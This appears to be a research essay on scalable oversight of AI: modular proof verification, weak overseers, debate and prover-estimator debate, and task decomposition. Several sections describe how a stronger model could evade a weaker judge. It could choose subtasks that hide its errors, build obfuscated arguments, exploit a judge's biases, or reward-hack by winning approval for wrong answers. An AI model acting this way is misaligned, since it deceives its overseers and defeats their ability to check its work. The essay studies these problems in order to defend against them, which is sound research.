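*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested a more careful version of isolation on harder material. A model rewrites a proof as a series of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument connecting them. The premises and conclusion serve as Tony Hoare's preconditions and postconditions, but in ordinary mathematical language. The model then checks each module in a separate call, which also includes the premises and conclusions of any modules it depends on. A final call compares the reported errors with the original proof and dismisses false alarms.

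If the modules stay short, the length of the proof does not make any one check longer. Suppose that the premises, conclusion and argument of a module are each at most *L* characters long, and that a module inherits definitions from at most *D* levels above it. The material for one check then grows no faster than

*L* × (*L* + *D* + 1)

because a module of limited length can cite only a limited number of others. A longer proof requires more checks but not longer ones.

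In one competition problem, an earlier result established that a set *S* cannot contain both a number *d* and its negative, −*d*. A later step treated this as if it meant that all the non-zero numbers in *S* had the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 is a counterexample. The checker noticed the mistake when it had the exact earlier statement next to the argument that misused it.

Barkallah and colleagues compared their modular method with having a model read the whole proof at once. On 200 AI-written proofs for mathematical competitions, both methods found around 90% of the faulty steps after eight runs, but the modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps. On 100 research papers whose authors had later disclosed errors, the modular method found more of the errors and raised fewer apparent false alarms. Both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

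Another test used 16 AI-written attempts at research problems that mathematicians had refereed. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the 24 errors with the modular method and 54% without it. In both cases, about three-quarters of the errors it reported were real. The difference is only about three errors, but this test is stricter than the larger ones because the referees had recorded what was wrong as well as where.

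Some systems already depend on checks of this kind. *Danus* (2026) describes AI agents that produce new mathematics by adding proved facts to a shared graph. A separate checker sees only a proposed proof and the facts it cites. One theorem rested on 664 facts, in chains up to 54 facts long. The checker almost never accepted a flawed proof, and human reviewers caught the few it is known to have accepted. The checker has to be extremely accurate because if one accepted fact in 1,000 were wrong, and the errors were independent, all 664 facts would be right only about 51% of the time.

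### A checker weaker than the author

Few of these experiments test a weaker overseer checking a stronger model. In the tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, almost every checker was more capable than the small model that wrote the solutions. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had each of 15 models check answers written by all 15, and wrong answers from stronger models were harder to reject. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake.

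Isolation should help in some of these cases, because a checker who doesn't see the later steps can't be reassured by their consistency. But the checker still has to understand the step that went wrong. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models looked for the first error in proofs by leading AI systems. The strongest checkers gained most from judging every step instead of just naming the first error, while weaker ones could do worse. This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues, who found that weak checkers gained most from splitting. The results differ possibly because a short factual claim is easy to compare with a document, while a short proof step can still be too difficult for a weak model.

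Some steps are hard to check even when the finished answer is easy to check. In a completed Sudoku, anyone can confirm that no number repeats in a row, column or box. With most of the grid empty, it may take much longer to tell whether a particular 7 can be part of a solution. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a general version of this for logic circuits. Checking a complete set of inputs is quick, but deciding whether a solution is still possible after setting one input is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. An overseer should check the finished answer to such problems rather than each step.

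Barkallah and colleagues provide the more encouraging evidence. Their modular method also improved the results of GPT-5.4 nano and mini, the smaller versions of GPT-5.4, on 35 of the research papers. Leading AI systems wrote the competition proofs, and the main checker, GPT-5.4 mini, was newer than those systems, so it may not have been weaker. In the earlier result, GPT-3.5 was clearly weaker than GPT-4, whose programs it judged, but it may simply have rejected more programs.

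A weak overseer may also struggle to find the premises. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) describes a method that combines several models' solutions into one graph. When a small model, Qwen3-8B, built the graphs, accuracy was 68.3%, slightly below the 68.9% from a simple majority vote. The method beat the vote only when a larger model built the graphs. Errors that several models shared also gained weight in the graph, just as correct steps did.

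### Less context, better premises or smaller pieces?

Isolating a step usually makes the piece to be checked smaller, removes irrelevant material, and requires someone to state which premises the step needs. Barkallah and colleagues separated some of these changes by removing parts of their method and running GPT-5.4 mini on the same competition proofs.

| What the checker received | Result compared with reading the original proof once |
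|---|---|
| One original step per call, with the whole proof | More errors missed, but fewer false alarms |
| One original step per call, with only the problem | Far worse than with the whole proof |
| The whole rewritten proof in one call | Better |
| One rewritten module per call, without the final review | Worse |
| One rewritten module per call, with the final review | Best |

Concentrating on one step at a time did not help by itself. When the checker did this with the whole proof in view, it needed about 56 calls to find as many errors as a single reading of the proof. It did even worse when shown the step without its context, partly because the benchmark counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake, which a checker can't detect without seeing the earlier steps.

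Stating the premises and conclusions helped even when the checker read everything at once. Checking the modules separately helped further, but only when followed by the final review. That review dismissed false alarms, regraded every original step, and could report errors that the isolated checks had missed. The best method therefore combined isolated checks with a reading of the whole, which strict factored cognition would not allow.

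There is reasonable evidence that removing irrelevant context helps, but it is older. When Ling and colleagues had ChatGPT check one step at a time, its accuracy was 57% if it saw every earlier statement and 69% if it saw only the cited premises. Without the worked example, though, its accuracy with only the cited premises was 53%. Akhter and colleagues found a similar benefit from matching evidence to each claim, using Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model. Barkallah and colleagues did not test a checker that saw the whole rewritten proof while checking each module, so their results don't show how much irrelevant context still distracts current models.

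The evidence is strongest for supplying the premises each step needs and weakest for making the pieces small. An overseer who can make only one improvement should therefore ask for an explicit list of what each step relies on before asking for shorter steps. However, in the experiments on proofs and arithmetic, these lists came from a model that had no incentive to omit anything.

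## What happens when the stronger model chooses the subtasks?

An overseer who can't do a task often can't divide it either, so the stronger model has to propose the subtasks. If training has rewarded that model for winning approval, it may choose subtasks that make its mistakes hard to find. One possible safeguard is to have a second model look for those mistakes.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method of this kind, called debate, in 2018. One model defends an answer and another attacks it. They narrow their disagreement to smaller and smaller claims until they reach one the overseer can judge, and whoever is right about that claim wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate over a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program. The reviewing model claims one function returns the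 wrong value for a certain input. The coding model traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library of ready-made code, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The overseer then only has to look up the version, and she can do that without understanding the pull request.

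In theory, the overseer has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation made of simple logical steps, each combining two earlier values. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other names a step that is wrong. If there are *s* steps, the overseer needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits (ones and zeros). For about a million steps, that means 20 bits to identify the disputed step, one for its result and two for the values it combines. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the wrong step. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error.

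### A flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of judges who reasoned well but knew less physics (*Debate update*). A dishonest debater could often make what they call an obfuscated argument, which both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. As far as they could tell, a debater could make one for every physics question they were studying.

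They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and RSA encryption relies on such factors being infeasible to find. Suppose a dishonest debater says that the number is prime. In a slightly simplified version of the example, this debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor between 2 and *X*, and none between *X* and its square root. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, because the number is not prime, but can't tell which. If the honest debater could pick the false claim each time the range was halved, about 1,024 choices would lead to a factor and break the encryption.

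A wrong choice leads the debate to a true claim, and the dishonest debater wins. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is hard, so failing to find one proves little. The physics arguments were harder to expose. An experienced debater might feel that an opponent's approach was needlessly messy but be unable to justify that feeling to someone who hadn't solved many physics problems.

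The method for building these arguments is quite general. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends both points in the same way.

In formal logic, the recipe produces exactly one false claim. Suppose *F* is false, and *A* is equally likely to be true or false. The dishonest debater claims "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". The first claim is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true, so nobody who is unsure about *A* can tell which claim is false. Each claim can then be split using another uncertain statement, which doubles the number of claims without adding a second false one, so after ten rounds one claim in 1,024 is false.

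Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments, and less than half of each took around 30 claims. The debaters' biggest disagreement about any final claim was whether it was certain or 96% likely, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. A step the judge checks is always right in an honest argument and almost always right in an obfuscated one. An overseer could refuse to trust any long argument that depends on every step, but she would then lose many correct answers.

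### Tidy steps that do not help

The argument about RSA-2048 is modular by the standards of software design. If the debaters keep halving the range, each claim eventually concerns a single number, such as "7,919 does not divide RSA-2048". This claim has high cohesion because it has one purpose, and it passes the one-sentence test that Stevens and colleagues proposed for modules. It also has low coupling, since a checker can settle it with one division without knowing anything about the other claims. But there are about 10³⁰⁸ such claims, and the answer is wrong if even one is false.

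Obfuscated arguments can also be untidy. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a pull request that puts all the code for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where. Better structure might expose some of them, as it did in the contest programs that Wen and colleagues studied, but it would not expose the factor of RSA-2048.

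Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would reveal a problem. Random checks would do that if the argument is short, or if its conclusion would still hold with a few steps wrong. Suppose an argument has a million steps and the overseer checks 100 of them. If one false step ruins the conclusion, and the argument contains only one, she has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it. If it takes 100,000 false steps to ruin the conclusion, and the argument contains that many, she has a 99.997% chance of finding at least one.

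### Writing out the whole argument

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the first debater write out a complete argument in steps that a person could judge, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) do in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The second debater reads all of it and points to a mistake, and the overseer checks only that step. A debater could not defend the claim that RSA-2048 is prime by listing 10³⁰⁸ divisions, because the list would be too long to write. The method is doubly efficient because it saves work for both the honest debater and the overseer. The honest debater can win with little more computing than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

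Writing out the argument can still take a lot of work. In the pull-request example, the coding model would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The method also assumes that both models can predict very accurately what a person would say about each step.

People do not always agree about a step. Suppose a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because its methods have a clear flaw. The model has to state how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If the other model objects, the overseer asks a group of people whether the flaw is there. The first model wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

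Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the procedure to be *K*-Lipschitz, which limits how far the final answer can move when people's judgements change slightly:

|*P*(*M* answers yes, using *O*) − *P*(*M* answers yes, using *O′*)| < *K* × (largest value of |*P*(*O* says yes to *z*) − *P*(*O′* says yes to *z*)|)

*M* is the procedure, such as the plan for the review of caffeine research, *O* is human judgement, *O′* is any other source of judgements, and *z* is any question that a person might have to answer during the procedure. The condition must hold for every input to *M*. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K* percentage points.

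Suppose a report passes only if people approve all of its 100 steps, and each step has a 99.9% chance of approval. The report then has a 90% chance of passing. If people become slightly stricter and each step's chance falls to 98.9%, the report's chance falls to 33%. A one-point drop for each step has caused a 57-point drop for the report, so *K* is at least 57. If instead the report passes when people approve most of the 100 steps, and each has a 75% chance of approval, *K* is only about 3.

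The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so the method saves work only if *K* is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps, which is 1,000 for an argument of a million steps. The proof shows how the number of judgements grows, but not how many would be needed in practice. With the constants in the published version, the overseer would need about 20 million judgements of the disputed step even if *K* were 1.

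### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Prover-estimator debate is meant to prevent obfuscation without making anyone write out the whole argument. In the original kind of debate, the second debater loses if it fails to find the false subclaim. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026, the second debater (the estimator) only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the first (the prover) has to show that these estimates are wrong.

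1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right. It then divides the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator says how likely every combination of true and false subclaims is, which also gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. A program draws one combination at random, using the estimator's probabilities, and works out whether the original claim would be true in that case. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it was wrong.
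5. The prover picks one subclaim to continue with, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 5 for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, the overseer judges the remaining claim herself, and her verdict takes the place of the random draw.

In each round, the prover receives

stake × *a* × (*m* − *p*)

where *p* is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and *m* is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The prover sets *a* to 1 if it thinks *p* is too low, −1 if it thinks *p* is too high, and 0 if it thinks *p* is about right. The estimator receives the opposite amount. The stake rises by the same factor in every round. The prover also gets a small payment at the start, which is larger on average if the estimator agrees with its answer.

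Suppose a claim is true but the estimator gives it only a 30% chance, and the prover says this is too low. If the estimator is honest about the subclaims, its new probabilities imply the claim is true, and the prover wins 70% of the stake. To avoid this loss, the estimator has to give false probabilities for the subclaims too. The prover can then continue with the subclaim where the estimator is most wrong. Eventually, either the estimator gives an honest probability or the overseer gives the true answer, and by then the stake is high enough that the prover wins more than it lost earlier.

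Suppose the prover makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Without finding the flaw, the estimator can say that exactly one subclaim is false and give each a 10% chance of being the false one. This is consistent with its estimate that the whole claim is false, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, and the estimator is wrong about it by only ten percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again, the estimator still doesn't need to find the flaw, and its error shrinks to about one point.

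A code reviewer might do something similar. Spotting a bug by reading code is hard, but saying where bugs are likely and asking for tests is easier. The prover then has to supply enough reliable tests to show that the code is probably right, even if the estimator doubts each test a little.

### Stable and unstable arguments

The prover can be sure of winning with a correct argument only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Suppose the prover divides a claim into *q* subclaims. Let *z* be the list of their true answers and *z′* a list that may contain errors. *D* is the rule that turns the answers into a verdict on the claim. The division is ρ-stable if, for every ε greater than 0,

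*P*(*D*(*z′*) ≠ *D*(*z*)) ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each answer in *z′* has at most an ε chance of being wrong. In other words, the error in the conclusion is at most ρ times the largest error in any subclaim. This has to be true however the errors are related to each other.

Each ε here limits a marginal probability, the chance that one answer is wrong regardless of the others. The 2025 version of the protocol used conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the third subclaim is true if the first two are. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found that the main theorem was wrong because of how that version defined stability, and they corrected it for the 2026 version.

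Two hypothetical arguments illustrate the difference that stability makes. Each has ten subclaims, all of them true, and each subclaim's answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. The first argument's conclusion needs all ten subclaims, while the second's needs any six.

| | Needs all ten | Needs any six |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong conclusion if errors are independent | 40% | 0.006% |
| Chance of a wrong conclusion in the worst case | 50% | 10% |
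| Stability (ρ) | 10 | 2 |

The worst case for the first argument is that no two errors ever occur together, so each spoils the conclusion on a different occasion. The worst case for the second is that errors always come five at a time. The definition of stability uses the worst case, so ρ is 50 ÷ 5 = 10 for the first argument and 10 ÷ 5 = 2 for the second.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has one part about correct arguments and another about dishonest provers. The first part, completeness, says that a prover does well if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable. For nearly all such questions, its expected payoff is at least

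1 / ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever the estimator does. Here *d* is the number of times the prover divides a claim. If *d* is 5, the payoff is at least 1/64 when ρ is 2, but the guarantee falls to one in a million when ρ is 10. The number of debates needed before training has much effect also grows with ρᵈ, from 32 to 100,000 in this example.

The second part, soundness, says that for any prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most

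*c* / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where *c* is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is an allowance that the estimator can shrink by using more computing power. A prover that always lies therefore gets no more than η. Under suitable conditions, training that reaches an equilibrium of the game produces a prover that is almost always right.

The completeness result depends on stability, but the soundness result does not. Take the argument that needs all ten subclaims, and suppose that all ten are true. A dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one subclaim is false, which would make the conclusion certainly false, and give each a 10% chance of being that one. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion, but the honest prover can show an error of only ten percentage points in any one subclaim. An honest estimator would give exactly the same estimates for an obfuscated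 argument, so a protocol that let the prover win here would also have to accept some obfuscated arguments.

Stability is therefore necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Without it, the overseer may not get a correct answer even when both models have it, but a prover still gains nothing by being dishonest. The prover needs only one stable argument for the answer, and training should reward it for finding one.

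The theorem is about average payoffs, so it does not guarantee the right verdict in every debate. It also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof constructs one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities until the prover can't distinguish them from the truth. This requires already knowing the truth, so training would have to find such an estimator in some other way.

Another difficulty is that the computation the estimator needs grows with 8 to the power of *q*, the number of subclaims in each division. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. A few subclaims can be enough, though. For example, if any two out of three would support the conclusion, ρ is 1.5.

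### Why a count of dependencies misses stability

The two arguments in the table each have ten subclaims that lead directly to the conclusion, so any count of dependencies would give them the same score. They differ in how sensitive they are to errors, which stability measures.

That number can depend on the evidence as well as on the structure of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The majority would change only if a quarter of those favourable studies turned out to be wrong, so ρ is 4. More generally, if a share *s* of a large number of studies is favourable,

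ρ = *s* / (*s* − ½)

If 90% are favourable, ρ is 2.25, and if only 51% are, ρ is 51. The subtasks and the links between them are the same in every case, as they were for the company whose debts were £10 million.

More evidence can make an argument more stable, but removing connections does little. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) proved that arguments with enough independent evidence have a stable version, in which the conclusion rests on a majority of the evidence. Having several modules do the same job can therefore make a conclusion safe for an overseer to accept, though a software designer might consider the repetition wasteful. The overseer still needs some reason to believe that the evidence is independent. Even if any one of ten findings would be enough to support a conclusion, which makes ρ only 1, a shared error could make all ten fail together.

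The other criteria still matter when an argument is stable. An argument could have a low ρ and still consist of subclaims that each combine several questions, or that nobody can judge without reading the whole file. The overseer must be able to judge the claim that the debate ends on, so that claim still needs to be simple and come with its context.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) arrive at a similar condition in *How to Avoid Debate*. They object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which has to be truthful, and instead have a single model prove to the overseer that it has carried out a procedure correctly. The procedure must be robust, meaning its result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgements in it were different. The overseer can then check a sample of the judgements instead of all of them. If the result can withstand errors in a fraction ε of the judgements,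 the sample size is roughly proportional to 1/ε. They also cite a proof that not every procedure allows this shortcut, because when a result depends on every judgement being right, the overseer may have to check them all.

### Objections to prover-estimator debate

When Brown-Cohen and Irving published a summary of their first version, Beth Barnes replied that it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always thought the hard part was accepting honest arguments that resemble obfuscated ones, since an overseer can be safe by rejecting both. She also objected that the stability condition ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step.

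The looser 2026 definition allows ρ to be greater than 1, but it does not remove her objection. Suppose a prover divides a 1,024-step proof in half ten times. Each claim depends on both of its halves, so ρ is 2, and the number of debates needed for training grows with 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This is no better than checking the steps at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that models could prove exact mathematical claims in Lean and use debate for the rest.

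Barnes saw reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, and the honest debaters in her physics experiments could perhaps have won by using more independent lines of evidence. A better protocol might also recognise when debaters understand an argument well enough to locate any flaw in it. Debaters could locate a flaw in the proof that a primality test works, but not in the claim that a number has no factors.

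Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what happens if people have a consistent bias, such as doubting any claim that sounds negative. The prover could then choose subclaims that exploit that bias, and the estimator would lose either by disagreeing with the overseer or by contradicting itself. Irving called this a big issue but thought some protocols might withstand certain kinds of bias.

Irving also explained that the estimator has to know roughly what the prover knows. If the prover is a much stronger or very different model, it may be able to hide a flaw. The overseer can be weaker than both debaters, but a weak model cannot serve as the estimator. Developers could use two copies of the same model, provided each copy will expose the other's flaws.

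### Experiments with trained debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models and found that the method did not produce truthful reasoning. The debaters argued about answers to reading-comprehension questions, with a stronger model as the overseer. They learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in training.

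The test was harsh, however. Both debaters started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The estimator learned from verdicts on individual subclaims, which an overseer in a real debate would not have time to provide. Guan and Hou took a majority vote among several checks of each final claim to reflect the stability requirement, but this makes only the final verdict more reliable and does not make the prover's arguments stable. They also published their results a month before the corrected theorem appeared. The failure is a warning about training, but it is weak evidence about how capable models would do with stable arguments.

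A simpler kind of debate has worked better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematical problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. When the model only presented solutions, it learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its score from the judge kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write a short criticism of each solution, which the judge read before deciding.

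| Training method | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. More importantly, the judge remained about as good at recognising wrong answers, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. With an even weaker judge, the model learned to fool it sooner, but letting the model reply to the criticism made up for this.

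Kenton and colleagues had to limit each criticism to 150 words because the critic otherwise wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. The limit narrows the interface between the critic and the judge, as a software designer might, but it can also prevent the critic from explaining a real flaw clearly. The experiment also used mathematical problems, whose answers are easy to compare with a known result, so it does not test the open-ended questions for which an overseer would most need debate.

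Debate also seems to require a reasonably capable judge. In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* compared debate with consultancy, in which only one model advises the judge. It reported that debate did better on code, logic and mathematics problems when the judge was above a certain level of ability. The finding in the title of another paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), would matter to anyone planning to replace human judges with weaker models. Its debaters had three rounds to defend opposite statements and could not concede.

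None of these results shows how often a capable model would make obfuscated arguments. Irving says most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes would like future experiments to use well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and to measure whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably, since a method can beat a baseline and still be wrong too often to trust.

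In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Jacob Pfau suggested a way to test whether stable arguments are common. Two debaters would read a textbook proof and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, in front of a judge who can't see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clear. Pfau was not sure what independent evidence for such a judgement would look like.

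## Which tasks resist being divided?

Isolated checks, debate and iterated amplification all need someone to divide the task first. People do this well with many kinds of work. Factories divide the making of a car into hundreds of jobs, and firms that have had no contact with each other make parts that fit together. But a general method of oversight has to divide whatever question the overseer asks, then divide the subtasks, until every piece is small enough to judge. A single subtask that nobody can divide without losing something crucial may make the final answer wrong. If each subtask has a 99% chance of dividing well, independently of the others, a question that leads to 200 of them has only a 13% chance of dividing well throughout.

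### What companies suggest

Companies have strong financial reasons to divide intellectual work well, yet they still find it hard. A business owner who wants a contract but doesn't know the law has to explain her business to a lawyer who doesn't know it. Even if they talk for hours, an owner who was also a lawyer would probably write a better contract. An overseer who knows what she wants from a strong model but can't judge its expertise is in a similar position.

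Some tasks are hard to divide partly because the best solution to a problem in one part often lies in another. If a medical device has a noisy sensor, its makers could buy a better sensor, write software that removes the noise, or notice that doctors don't need such precise readings. Someone has to understand all three options to choose between them. Few people can do this, and hiring more specialists doesn't supply them. Participants in Ought's programming relay had the same difficulty, and spent their turns working out what the others had done.

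Large trees of workers may also favour persuasive answers over true ones. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores a dull sub-question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to hear about something else. If the argument is gripping but wrong, each person above might have a 50% chance of passing it on, compared with 10% for a dull mistake. After three levels, the gripping mistake has a 12.5% chance of surviving and the dull one has a 0.1% chance. This can happen even if everyone is honest. A tree with a million workers will produce many such messages, so the ones that reach the top may be very persuasive. Narrow interfaces should limit the problem, since a worker who may return only a price can't pass on an argument, but open questions usually need arguments.

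### Would copies of one worker do better?

Experience with companies may not carry over to factored cognition, where the workers could be copies of one person or one model. Economists usually explain the inefficiencies of firms and markets by assuming participants want different things. For example, a department may exaggerate its costs to protect its budget. If the workers share a goal and their labour is almost free, much of this waste should disappear. Copies could also develop an elaborate way of working together once, whereas a company has to teach its methods to every new employee.

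People who share a goal can still lack information they need. A manager may want only what is best for the company and still not know that a small change to a form will take another team a month of work. Well-meaning people also tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, and copies of them would presumably do the same. A much larger tree might not help, since large organisations often coordinate worse than small ones. But organisations regularly do things that no individual could, so the benefits of dividing work must often outweigh the drawbacks.

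The relay is also weaker evidence against division than it looks. Before it began, at least one researcher who was fairly hopeful about factored cognition predicted that ten minutes would be too short to explain a hard puzzle to someone else, and would have expected more from half-hour turns.

Dividing up mathematics is more promising than dividing up work that touches the physical world. Later steps in a proof need only a lemma's exact statement, but the specification of a factory machine seldom covers everything that will matter once the machine is running.

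### Splitting work among AI agents

In experiments with AI agents, the effect of dividing work depended heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools and a similar computing budget. In one kind of team, a coordinating agent divided the task and combined the findings. In another, the agents worked separately and their results were joined without first being compared. The table shows the average share of tasks each arrangement completed.

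| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could study a company's official filings while another read the news and a third looked at its operations. A single agent had to do these things in turn and ran out of capacity to do them thoroughly. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could craft a wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. The coordinator instead assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting assignment was necessary, because the lookup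 took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues scored each set of tasks for complexity, based partly on how far later steps depend on earlier ones. Teams did much better than single agents on the financial tasks and much worse on the Minecraft tasks, yet the two sets had nearly the same complexity scores (0.41 and 0.42). A statistical model with 20 parameters correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out cases, but it predicted success rates poorly on a new kind of task. The most robust finding was that extra agents seldom helped when one agent alone succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

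The equivalent question for oversight is also unanswered. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues wrote that it "remains open" which tasks divide usefully and how to preserve the purpose of the oversight when they do.

A task that is hard to divide among agents may still be easy to check in pieces. In a crafting game, agents can't craft an item before they have the materials, but once the whole sequence of moves exists, an overseer can check the moves in any order, using only the state of the game before and after each one. The Towers of Hanoi has the same structure, which is why separate model calls could handle a million consecutive moves. Long chains of dependent steps therefore prevent agents from working in parallel, but an overseer can still check each step in isolation unless it depends on more than a short record of what came before.

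### From a tree to a graph

In a strict tree of sub-questions, people working on neighbouring questions can't use each other's answers. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025) had a model number its subtasks and refer to them by number, which turns the tree into a graph. In one example, the task is to replace each of the names Lucy, Abdou and Olivier with its length plus one, reverse the list and return the first two items. One subtask produces the list 5, 6, 8, and another refers to that subtask by number and reverses the list. A program waits for the first subtask's answer before starting the second.

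Experiments with Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, compared dividing a task with repeatedly trying to solve it whole. When the task was to join up letters from a list of words, dividing it helped only once the list reached somewhere between 20 and 50 words, or between 10 and 20 if the prompt contained only general examples. When the task was to replace words with their lengths and reverse the list, the threshold was between five and seven words.

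A formula in the paper explains why there is a threshold. If every step has to go right, the chance of a correct answer is

*d* × *m* × *u*₁ × *u*₂ × … × *u*ₙ

where *d* is the chance of a good division, *m* the chance of combining the answers correctly, and each *u* the chance of getting one subtask right. Dividing can beat a direct attempt only if *d* × *m* is greater than the chance of solving the whole problem directly, and if each subtask is easier than the whole. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a direct attempt succeeds 70% of the time, and that *d* and *m* are both 90%. With four subtasks that each succeed 95% of the time, the divided version succeeds only 66% of the time. If the subtasks succeed 98% of the time, it succeeds 75% of the time.

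The method can do better than the formula's estimate because the model that combines the answers also sees the original question, and its instructions allow it to correct mistakes. Sometimes a model wrote a reference incorrectly and produced a subtask such as "Reverse the following list:" with no list. The combining model could notice this and solve the larger problem itself. A weaker overseer could also notice the missing list but might not be able to solve the larger problem. Both test problems were artificial and easy to divide, and the researchers warn that some problems, especially in the natural sciences, are not easy to divide.

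### Properties that no single part contains

Even when every part is right, the whole can be misleading, inconsistent or unsafe. Suppose 60 trials have tested a drug and half found a benefit. A model's report cites 20 of the trials and describes each one accurately, but 18 of the 20 are favourable. Twenty people who each check one citation will approve them all. The selection is unfair, and someone can discover this only by comparing the share of favourable trials in the report with the share among all 60.

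Contradictions can be just as hard to see for an overseer who checks only one part. One chapter of a report might treat plan A as cheaper than plan B, a later chapter B as cheaper than C, and a third C as cheaper than A. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't, so comparing claims in pairs would not reveal the problem. Checking every group of three would, but a report with 40 claims has 9,880 such groups.

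Security can fail through a combination of harmless parts. A hospital might publish a table of diagnoses with dates of birth and postcodes but no names, and a separate page with its volunteers' names, dates of birth and postcodes. Each looks safe on its own, but anyone who has both can look up a volunteer's illness. As with cross-cutting concerns in a program, no single part is responsible for preventing this.

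An overseer can assign someone to follow one property through all the parts. In the report about the three plans, this person would read only the statements about cost and would find the circle quickly. The job has high cohesion because it serves one purpose, but it gives up isolation. It works only for properties that somebody has thought to list. Checking the work as a whole can catch problems nobody listed, but the work may be too long for anyone to read. The overseer could read a summary instead, but it may leave out what she needs, as OpenAI's book summaries did.

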